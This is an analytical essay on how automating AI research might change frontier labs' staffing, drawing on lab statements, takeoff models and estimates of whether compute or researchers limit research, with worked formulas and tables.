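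These suggestions do not commit Anthropic to anything. If a lab followed them, the usual signs of automation would be much harder to interpret. Reassignment would leave headcount unchanged but move people from research into jobs such as oversight or sales. Paying people whether or not they were needed would hide even that change, so a lab could list 5,000 employees, 2,000 of them as researchers, while needing only 50.

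Money would probably not be the main obstacle, because salaries are small next to the cost of computing power, as they are at OpenBrain. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026, as Rijo reports, enough to pay 5,000 people $1 million each. That spending led to an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit the quarter before. A lab in financial trouble would save more by renting fewer chips than by dismissing researchers, but it might still dismiss researchers if it thought the chips contributed more.

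Amodei also distinguishes between customers who use AI to do the same work with fewer people and those who use it to do more work with the same number. He would like to steer companies towards doing more, but expects the market to produce both. A lab in a close race has an obvious reason to keep its researchers and do more research. It has less reason to keep all its staff in departments such as accounting, where doing ten times as much would be pointless, so a frontier lab could well make its first cuts outside research. Amodei regards all these measures as ways to gain time, because he expects AI to be able to do everything eventually.

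### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

OpenAI describes its targets as jobs. In September 2026, it said in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A human intern carries out tasks that a more experienced person chooses and checks. Taken at face value, the first target implies that a lab would hire different people, because with plenty of automated interns it has less reason to hire beginners and more need of staff who can supervise. OpenAI's own estimate for October was that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, so someone still has to notice when the other 54% go wrong.

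A lab that hires fewer beginners may also run short of supervisors later, since people usually learn to judge research by first doing it under someone else. Any shortage would matter little if the 2028 target is met, but a ten-year delay would make it a serious problem.

"Automated AI researcher" could mean an AI that replaces a typical researcher, which would leave the best people choosing the experiments, much as at OpenBrain in early summer 2027. It could also mean an AI that matches the best researcher, which would leave hardly anyone with research to do. *AI 2027* puts only a few months between these two stages, but they have opposite implications for a lab's most valuable employees. The target does not specify which stage is meant. It implies that the lab would need fewer people for a given amount of research, but does not specify how much research the lab will do or how many people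 it will keep.

March 2028 is close to Amodei's range and falls within Clark's. The agreement is some evidence, since these people see unreleased models and internal data, but it is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. Two of the three come from the same company, and both companies watch the same trends and compete for the same investors and recruits.

### "Closing the loop" in Anthropic's prospectus

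On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, to prepare for selling shares to the public. One of its themes is "closing the loop", Anthropic's name for the stage at which agents build and train new models themselves. *When AI builds itself* places this stage after today's autonomous agents and dates it "20XX?".

By October, closing the loop had become Anthropic's core plan, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. By his reading, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic had been more cautious in June, when Favaro and Clark wrote that AI able to build its own successor was not inevitable, and that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

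If the plan succeeds completely, Anthropic will no longer need people to make its models better. The company might still want many more staff to oversee the agents or to sell what they produce, so the plan does not imply a smaller workforce. It does imply that Anthropic is trying to automate every necessary part of the research, whereas the "10% expands" argument depends on some necessary part staying human.

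The prospectus also has a figure that seems to compare agents directly with employees. Neely (2026) explains in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that Anthropic calculated what its own use of Claude would cost at the prices customers pay. In April 2026, the monthly value of this use exceeded the company's monthly spending on personnel, excluding pay in shares, for the first time. The value grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month.

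Anthropic does not pay these prices, so the comparison is hypothetical. If it halved the price of Claude, the value of its internal use would also halve, even though the agents would be doing the same amount of work. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic's staff were using agents far more in September than in January. It does not show how many people the company needs, because a lab can spend more on agents and on employees at the same time.

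Everyone quoted here has a commercial interest in these forecasts. Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents, so they benefit if customers believe that a small company with agents can do the work of a huge one. A plan to have AI build better AI makes Anthropic's shares more attractive if investors believe it. US law makes companies liable for false statements in a prospectus, which is a reason to trust the usage figures, but nobody can check a plan in the same way. Amodei's warnings about jobs are less obviously self-serving, since he proposes higher taxes that could fall on AI companies in particular.

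Lab leaders have an interest in not discussing how many of their own employees they will need. A lab that announced in 2026 that it would need few of its researchers by 2028 would have trouble hiring and keeping them, and until then it depends on them to build the system that would take over their work. Leaders have published dates for automated research but no staffing figures, and the lack of figures is therefore very weak evidence that they expect their headcount not to fall.

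## How takeoff models count human researchers

Lab leaders have published no staffing figures, but takeoff models include the number of human researchers as an input. For each stage of automation, readers can therefore use the equations to calculate how much faster research would go if a lab doubled its research staff, or how much slower it would go if everyone left.

### Inputs, a rule and a loop

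Takeoff models usually take human researchers, AI agents and research compute (the computing power a lab spends on experiments) as inputs. They use a rule to convert these inputs into progress, measured as software efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the lab can train an equally good AI model with half the computing power. Progress then feeds back into the inputs, because better software makes agents more capable, which lets them take over more of the research.

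Diminishing returns work against the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers in the field has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which in Forethought's model is enough for the feedback loop to outweigh diminishing returns. Because the comparison uses headcount to measure past effort, its result applies to the future only if AI labour can replace the extra researchers that each further doubling would otherwise require.

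### The value of one more researcher in METR's model

Human researchers' contribution is easiest to see in METR's February 2026 model. Thomas Kwa designed it to be simpler than the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa built it in about 15 hours and describes the parameter values as educated guesses.

The model divides research into tasks. AI does a share f of them, and people work only on the rest. Every task is necessary, and extra work on one cannot make up for missing work on another. AI does its own tasks so fast that they never hold anything up. If the lab has L researchers, they all move to the remaining tasks, so

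labour on each remaining task = L ÷ (1 − f).

Suppose 1,000 researchers share 100 equally large tasks, with ten people on each. If AI takes over 90 of the tasks, each of the other ten gets 100 people. Those ten tasks now limit the lab's progress, so the lab in effect has ten times as much labour as before. In general, when AI does a fraction f of the tasks, effective labour is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99% of them. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

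Ten times the labour does not make research ten times faster, because researchers get in each other's way and their experiments need computing power. Kwa therefore uses exponents:

research output = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where C is compute, and α and ζ say how strongly output responds to labour and to compute. A further parameter makes software harder to improve as it gets better. With an illustrative α of 0.5 and constant compute, ten times the labour raises output by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. If the lab now doubles its headcount to 2,000, output rises by the square root of two, which is another 41%.

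Doubling the staff adds 41% to output regardless of f, the share of tasks that AI does. But each additional researcher adds more in absolute terms as automation raises output. One more researcher on top of 1,000 adds about 0.05%. When AI does 90% of the tasks, output is 3.2 times as large, so that researcher adds as much as 3.2 would have before automation. When AI does 99%, the researcher adds as much as ten would have.

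Kwa's own range for α is lower, from about 0.1 to 0.35, so people matter less than in the illustration:

| Labour exponent α | Output when AI does 90% of tasks, compared with no AI | Gain from doubling headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 7% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 15% |
| 0.35 | 2.2 times | 27% |
| 0.5 (illustration) | 3.2 times | 41% |

At the bottom of the range, doubling a lab's research staff would make it only 7% faster. But with no human researchers (L = 0), the lab would produce nothing, however close f gets to 1, so it never even reaches what Ajeya Cotra calls adequacy. This follows from one of Kwa's deliberately conservative assumptions, that AI gets ever closer to doing all the research but never does all of it.

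The formula also assumes that all 1,000 researchers can move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the last tenth of the work is choosing experiments and only 200 of the 1,000 are good at it. Labour on those tasks is then equivalent to 200 ÷ 0.1 = 2,000 people, twice the original level rather than ten times, and the other 800 add nothing. That lab looks much more like OpenBrain in June 2027, where most people contribute nothing to progress and the lab relies heavily on a few.

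Kwa assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. A lab with 1,000 researchers at the start of 2026 would have 8,000 at the start of 2029 and about 10,600 at the start of 2032, the year the median simulation reaches 99% automation.

In this projection, hiring accounts for more than a third of the growth in labour, counted in doublings. Kwa puts f, the automated fraction, between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. As f rises from the middle of that range to 99%, automation multiplies labour by about 60 and hiring multiplies it by about ten. Even so, the date of 99% automation is not very sensitive to how much labour matters relative to compute, because both grow fast.

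### What happens when agents can do the last tasks

If AI can do every task, the model adds human and AI labour together. In a lab with AI labour equivalent to 1.5 million human workers, as at OpenBrain, 3,000 more people then increase total labour by 0.2% and, with an exponent of 0.5, output by 0.1%. Just before that point, when AI still couldn't do a few tasks, doubling the staff would have raised output by 41%. In such a model, the value of people holds steady or rises while some tasks still require them, and collapses once none do.

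Part of this cliff comes from sorting tasks into those AI can do and those it cannot. Agents may well do the last tasks badly at first and then passably. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on the remaining tenth of a lab's tasks, and agents begin to contribute to the same tasks. The table measures the agents' contribution by the number of people it would take to match it, again with an exponent of 0.5:

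| Agents' labour on the remaining tasks | Gain from doubling the staff | Slowdown if all the researchers left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 100% |
| 1,000 people | 22% | 29% |
| 9,000 people | 5% | 5% |
| 99,000 people | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The loss from working without people falls most at an early stage, dropping from 100% to 29% as soon as agents can do as much of the remaining work as the researchers. That is close to the 25% at which Cotra would call it full automation. The researchers would still be useful, but the lab could continue without them.

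How sudden this would feel depends on how fast the agents improve at these tasks. Going from 1,000 to 99,000 takes between six and seven doublings. That would take a little over two years if each doubling took four months, which is long enough for a company to stop recruiting and let people leave. At one doubling a month, it would take about seven months, and many of the people hired at the beginning would still be new to their jobs.

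AI can also replace people indirectly, when more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. For example, agents might run 20 mediocre experiments in place of one that a good researcher would have chosen. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero in Kwa's model. For coding tasks, the AI Futures Model uses a value equivalent to one third, which is still low. With f at 0.9 and unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, total labour then rises 32-fold, instead of tenfold as in Kwa's model, and doubling the number of people still doubles it. Weak substitution therefore makes research faster, but people are still needed. Above an elasticity of 1, enough AI labour on the automated tasks could make up for having nobody on the others.

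### AI 2027's takeoff supplement

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland set out a series of milestones, estimated how long people alone would need to get from each to the next, and then sped up that work by the AI R&D progress multiplier. They did not use the kind of production rule described above.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
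|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence: far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

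The people in the third column are a hypothetical research staff of fixed size, with fixed hardware and no help from the new AI. Their working time is the unit for measuring how much work is left. Estimates in this unit quickly become uncertain. The 80% range for the 19-year figure is 2.3 to 380 years, and the range for the 95-year figure has an upper end of a million years.

Human employees appear mainly at the first milestone, where elite scientists direct large teams of agents that carry out their ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman coders make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster. Much of that gain comes from using compute better, for example by catching bugs before an experiment starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. At the second milestone, AI does all the research labour.

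The supplement also estimates that 30 times as many researchers working in parallel would make research about three times faster, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6. That corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.32, so doubling the staff would speed up research by roughly 25%, or 9% to 44% across the range. The central figure is near the top of Kwa's range. Both estimates rest on judgement rather than measurement, but neither suggests that doubling a lab's staff would double its pace.

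Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that people might stay useful even after AI matches the best human researchers, because the agents are mostly copies of one another and may share the same blind spots. They guess "wildly" that this lack of diversity would reduce a workforce of superhuman AI researchers to between about 25% and 95% of the speed it would otherwise have. Even a small group of people would be worth far more than its share of the labour if it could catch what all the copies miss. The supplement has no estimate of how much of the lost speed people could recover.

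Kokotajlo and Lifland also reject the simple use of Amdahl's law. By that argument, if researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI cannot speed up, research can never go more than ten times faster. They reply that AI could also choose better experiments. If people still had to carry out every experiment by hand but learned three times as much from each one, research would go three times faster even though no experiment took less time. This is a fair objection to Kwa's model, which does not treat research taste as a separate skill. It also means that the value of the staff's remaining work depends partly on who or what chooses that work.

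### The AI Futures Model: coding first, then taste

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these calculations with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole path from current AI to superintelligence. In the first of its three stages, AI automates coding. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers, and the equations no longer include them.

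The first stage ends with the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The more exact December version requires the AI, working on its own with 5% of the lab's compute, to get as much coding done as the engineers would without any AI.

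The automated coder milestone applies Cotra's parity to coding. Despite its wording, it does not forecast layoffs, because a lab at parity would normally want to keep both its engineers and its AI agents. If agents and engineers each did the same amount of work and their output simply added up, dismissing the engineers would halve the lab's coding labour. If they were good at different things, the loss would be much larger. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that when the automated coder arrives, engineers with AI will be about 20 times as productive as engineers without it. Since the AI alone would only match engineers without AI, a lab that dismissed its engineers at that point would lose about 95% of its coding output. Engineers may therefore be more productive than ever when the automated coder arrives. They become dispensable later, as the AI gets better at the tasks it still does poorly.

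The size of the model's human labour force, like that of Kwa's, is an assumption set outside the model. Its developers expect the labour force to grow more slowly in future, partly because the supply of recruits is limited. The AI Futures Project told a reader that projected growth in both compute and human labour slows over time. Adding more people in parallel also brings diminishing returns. According to a summary of the equations that Kwa posted under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the December announcement, the default exponent is 0.5, so doubling the coding labour makes coding about 41% faster, before accounting for any shortage of compute for experiments. In the same discussion, one of the model's developers says that growth in human labour affects the length of the takeoff less than growth in compute does.

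Research taste works differently, and here the model comes closest to describing who would lose their job. Researchers vary in taste. The median researcher scores 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile scores 3.7. AI replaces everyone whose taste is worse than its own, and the lab's overall taste is the average of the result. An AI with mediocre taste thus replaces the weakest researchers first and changes little. The following figures apply that rule to a lab whose researchers follow the assumed distribution:

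| AI's taste, ranked among the lab's researchers | Lab's average taste, compared with people alone | Loss of taste if all the people left |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 4% higher | 34% |
| Median | 12% higher | 18% |
| 90th percentile | 61% higher | 2% |

In this model, human researchers lose their value gradually, and they lose most of it before AI surpasses the best of them. By the time AI reaches the 90th percentile of researchers, only the top tenth still contribute, and they add just 2%. By contrast, *AI 2027* attributes half the pace of progress in roughly the same period to a small group of people.

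The difference comes from taking an average, in which a researcher with superb taste counts as only one person, even if that researcher sets the direction for hundreds of others. Kwa raises this objection in the discussion and suspects that the top 0.3% of people contribute more than the model accounts for. One of the developers replies that they had meant to replace the average but did not get to it in time, and adds that the model does not really cover how human and AI taste might complement each other. So the table probably understates how long the best people matter, though it may be about right for a researcher of average ability.

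The second stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, described as making "all human researchers obsolete". Progress in the third stage can then be very fast or gradually stall. It is fastest if better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, which happens in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, and further progress would rely on new compute. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years. A lab that still needs its engineers might then have anywhere from a few months to many years before AI can do everyone's job.

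### How the dates moved

The authors have changed their minds about the timing twice, in opposite directions. These are their personal medians, which take the model into account but do not simply repeat it:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

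The automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder because it does not have to be as cheap and fast. The last row therefore implies slightly slower progress than the first, even though the years are the same.

The December change came mostly from better modelling. With Lifland's median parameters, the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to AI having a smaller effect on research before that milestone. The old model had left out diminishing returns and, partly because of a bug, overestimated how much early AI would speed up research. New parameter estimates account for about one year, and treating compute for experiments as a separate input accounts for about another. The fifth year comes from slower projected growth in the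 leading lab's compute and human workforce. Forecasts of hiring therefore affect forecasts of automation, but not the reverse.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April 2026 in response to new evidence. It relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he required of an automated coder, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. Fast revenue growth from coding agents also supported earlier forecasts.

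The AI Futures Project was uneasy about relying on time horizons, since nobody knows which one would be enough to replace a coding staff. Kokotajlo had written in December that uplift in coding would be a better trend to follow if the data existed. On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update that added uplift and company revenue as alternative guides. This time the dates became only slightly earlier. All three methods gave Kokotajlo much the same answer, which is some reason for confidence, although he chose the parameters for each. The update also forecast a somewhat slower takeoff, because it counted the time it takes to train a new model before the lab can benefit from better methods. It stated more clearly that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. No further timelines update had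 appeared by late November.

A lab would have had difficulty planning its hiring around these forecasts. Between December and April, Lifland's estimate of when AI could do the work of a coding staff shifted by more than a year and a half, longer than many engineers take to become fully productive in a new field.

### Pay, hiring, management and the rest of the company

None of these models of AI research forecasts headcount, because the modellers set the number of people as an input. A decision to hire more researchers also depends on several things besides their effect on progress.

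The models' equations leave out pay, most obviously, and the value of a month's lead over a competitor, so they can't show whether hiring more researchers is worthwhile. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, each costs $1 million a year, and the labour exponent is 0.2. Doubling the staff would cost an extra $1 billion a year and make research 15% faster. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra speed is worth to the lab and how much faster research would go if the lab spent the money on chips instead.

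Takeoff models also assume that people are available immediately and spend all their time on research. In practice, recruits need months to learn how a lab works, and researchers spend part of their day directing agents and checking their work. If the 1,000 researchers in the earlier example spent half their time on this supervision, the labour on the remaining tasks would rise fivefold instead of tenfold, and output would rise 2.2 times instead of 3.2. A lab might respond by hiring more people to supervise or by automating the supervision, but the models include neither response.

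Models of the whole economy include some factors that other takeoff models leave out. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines the automation of labour with investment and the cost of expanding production quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI software research in GATE depends on how much of the world's output is invested in it, so takeoff is less explosive than in models where better software directly speeds up research. This dependence on investment is closer to how a company funds hiring, but GATE doesn't model the staff of individual labs.

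The lab models leave out commercial staff, so the size of a lab's sales force has no effect on their results. The nearest thing in the AI Futures Model is a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given three months and the resources of a large technology company, this AI could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, presumably including most of a lab's accountants and many of its sales staff. The authors warn that the model's step from research ability to general ability is very rough.

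## Whether computing power or people limit research

A lab should spend its next $1 billion on whichever its research is short of, researchers or chips. If experiments already wait weeks for chips, adding researchers or AI agents will only make the queue longer, however fast the agents write code. That lab should rent more chips, and the people most worth keeping are those who can tell which experiments to run first. If chips sit idle because nobody has a good experiment ready, the lab should hire researchers.

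Forecasters call a shortage of chips for experiments the compute bottleneck. *AI 2027* includes this bottleneck in its scenario, which is partly why the AI equivalent of 1.5 million coders speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold at OpenBrain, its fictional lab. The severity of the bottleneck in real labs is still disputed, and it affects how many researchers a lab would want and what it would pay them.

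### Two inputs and one crucial number

The standard formula combines research compute K and labour L into research output Y:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

L is the combined work of people and agents, and a is the weight on compute. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, meaning that plenty of one is little use without the other. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas case.

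Suppose a = 0.5 and K = L = 1, so that output is also 1. Agents then raise L to 100, and the lab gets no new chips. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98.

More labour can shrink the second term in the bracket but not the first, so output can never pass 2. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² ≈ 30,

with no upper limit. The next step would also be very different in the two labs:

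| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Gain from doubling labour again | Gain from doubling compute instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1 | 10 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 30 | 89% | 8% |

At σ = 0.5, the lab should not give up 1% of its chips to double its workforce a second time, even if the extra workers cost nothing.

The ceiling of 2 also depends on the starting point, where labour and compute were equally scarce. A lab that began with L = 0.1 would have had an output of 0.18, which could have grown elevenfold before reaching the same ceiling. Spending gives a rough idea of where real labs start. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the lab has 1% more of that input. The paper cites an estimate that researchers'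 pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If pay is also a third of the cost of research, unlimited labour at σ = 0.5 would raise output by at most half.

Small changes in σ greatly change that limit. METR reports that the AI Futures Model's median for ρ is −0.15, which makes σ about 0.87. With the same one-third share, unlimited labour would then raise output about 15-fold. Lifland preferred a value below 1 because at σ = 1 a fixed staff with infinite chips would make infinite progress, which seemed implausible. Kwa, whose simpler model uses σ = 1, finds this less implausible and adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the years that matter. With equal weights and fixed compute, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output 6.8-fold at σ = 0.87 and 10-fold at σ = 1, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about σ.

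### Two opposite answers from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what labs had bought. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers. A lab that can easily use one in place of the other should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee. If labs minimise their costs, the formula implies

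ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r),

where H is headcount, w is pay and r is the price of compute. When pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by σ%.

The data consisted of 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook. Pay came from financial statements where available and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and similar sources. The data end before AI did much research, so labour here means people. The estimate was σ = 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

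Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its biggest models. Researchers may need experiments this large because a discovery that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more large experiments would not increase research output.

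The two versions disagree because they make the same calculation with opposite price changes. Suppose the price of computing power halves while the largest model takes eight times as much of it. A full-size experiment then costs four times as much. Over the same period, labs moved their spending from salaries towards computing power. If the input is computing power, it became cheaper and took a larger share of the budget, as happens when one input can replace another. If the input is full-size experiments, they became more expensive and still took a larger share, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

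Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with other data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, with raw computing power | σ, with full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the 0.89 in the last row is an exception because it is below 1. Pricing compute differently is enough to remove the evidence that labs can easily substitute chips for people.

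The statistics give one reason to doubt the first version. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. The second version, however, depends on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An error of the same size in every year would not affect σ, but a ratio that drifted over the decade could badly distort it.

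The headcounts are also a problem, because PitchBook counts researchers together with sales and operations staff. If labs added commercial staff faster than researchers, the later figures understate how much compute each researcher had, which would bias the first estimate of σ downwards. The calculation also treats all employees as equally able, so it cannot show whether an excellent researcher needs fewer experiments than an average one.

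### Why there was still no better estimate in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive and lists no other estimate of σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published the following month, cites Whitfill and Wu on the possible bottleneck but leaves experiments out of its model's equations.

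Past growth is a poor guide to whether computing power or people limit research, because both grew at about the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that lab staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency each grew roughly threefold a year, which leaves little evidence of what would have happened if only staff or only chips had grown.

One proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. This would be cheap, but the answers would have to be very precise. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% when the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.5, and by 46% when σ is 2. Few managers could distinguish between those two figures, but a hundredfold increase in labour would double output at σ = 0.5 and multiply it by 30 at σ = 2. Randomly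 giving teams different amounts of labour and compute would be more informative but much more expensive. AI agents could replace some of the people in such an experiment, which would reduce the cost and make very large increases in labour possible.

Labs could help by publishing how they divide their chips. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on running agents for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the company will report, which should eventually give outsiders data they can track over time.

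### What Anthropic's speed-up implies

Agents have already increased the labour available at Anthropic, so its recent progress partly tests whether computing power or people limit research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR evaluators spent 11 weeks examining the company and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on the analysis. The evaluators tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. Outsiders have to take much of this reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI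 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much extra labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because they account for only part of that progress. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally and σ = 1, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this guess to about tenfold to allow for diminishing returns. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

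It is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, which Cotra stresses is different from having ten times as many employees. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. A larger staff would have had to divide the work and coordinate, while faster researchers can finish analyzing one experiment sooner and start the next.

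In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a lab with faster researchers has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a threefold speed-up takes 7.4 times the labour if compute stays the same, but only three times the labour if compute also triples. After accounting for extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI is responsible for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

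Both calculations assume σ = 1, so neither can test that assumption, but they do suggest a test. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, labour alone could never triple the pace of algorithmic progress. If Anthropic had tripled it without speeding up the growth of its research compute, the strict version of the bottleneck would be wrong. Tadepalli objects that the company probably did speed up that growth, in which case its progress is compatible with a fairly tight bottleneck.

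### Can better researchers make do with fewer experiments?

The disagreement matters most to people who expect AI software to improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips, which they call a software-only singularity. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives this a 10–20% chance within three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. Even supporters of the idea take the computing bottleneck seriously. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls it one of the strongest objections.

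In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes sceptics who say that AI progress needs chips, which take years to add. *AI 2027* answers that smarter researchers use chips more efficiently. The sceptics reply that finding those efficiencies takes experiments, which also need chips. Perhaps very clever researchers could learn more from each experiment, but an AI would first have to be cleverer than the people it replaced. On that view, an intelligence explosion cannot start until AI has passed human level.

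Alexander concedes this is partly right but thinks AI can help earlier in many small ways. The same researchers would achieve more if they could think faster, even if adding researchers would not help. When the scenario's authors asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and the same compute, most said somewhat faster. The researchers were guessing about a situation they had not experienced. Whether many small gains add up to an explosion also depends on how quickly each one makes the next possible.

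In Whitfill and Wu's model, getting better at learning from each experiment acts like adding chips. If researchers can predict the behaviour of a full-size model from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand informative experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. This ability does not affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays constant. In the lab with 100 times the labour, σ = 0.5 and an output of 1.98, if someone gets the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, K is in effect 10 and output rises to 18. In a lab short of compute, one such person would raise output more than any number of additional coders.

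The case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on AI continuing to get better at designing small experiments and choosing among them, rather than on a high σ. The sceptics' best point is about timing, because agents that only match current researchers would add labour without improving those choices. If AI does not keep improving in this way and σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that growth with a fixed supply of chips becomes explosive only if each discovery makes the next one much easier. They consider that implausible, since human researchers could then have set off explosive growth by themselves.

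Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated how close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration. In their model, this requires each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. This favours the sceptics for now, but that may not be true in a year.

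Jobs would change even in a slow takeoff. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert rejects the idea of a fast takeoff, but he writes in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that current tools are abruptly transforming engineering and research work.

### Headcount, seniority and pay on each view

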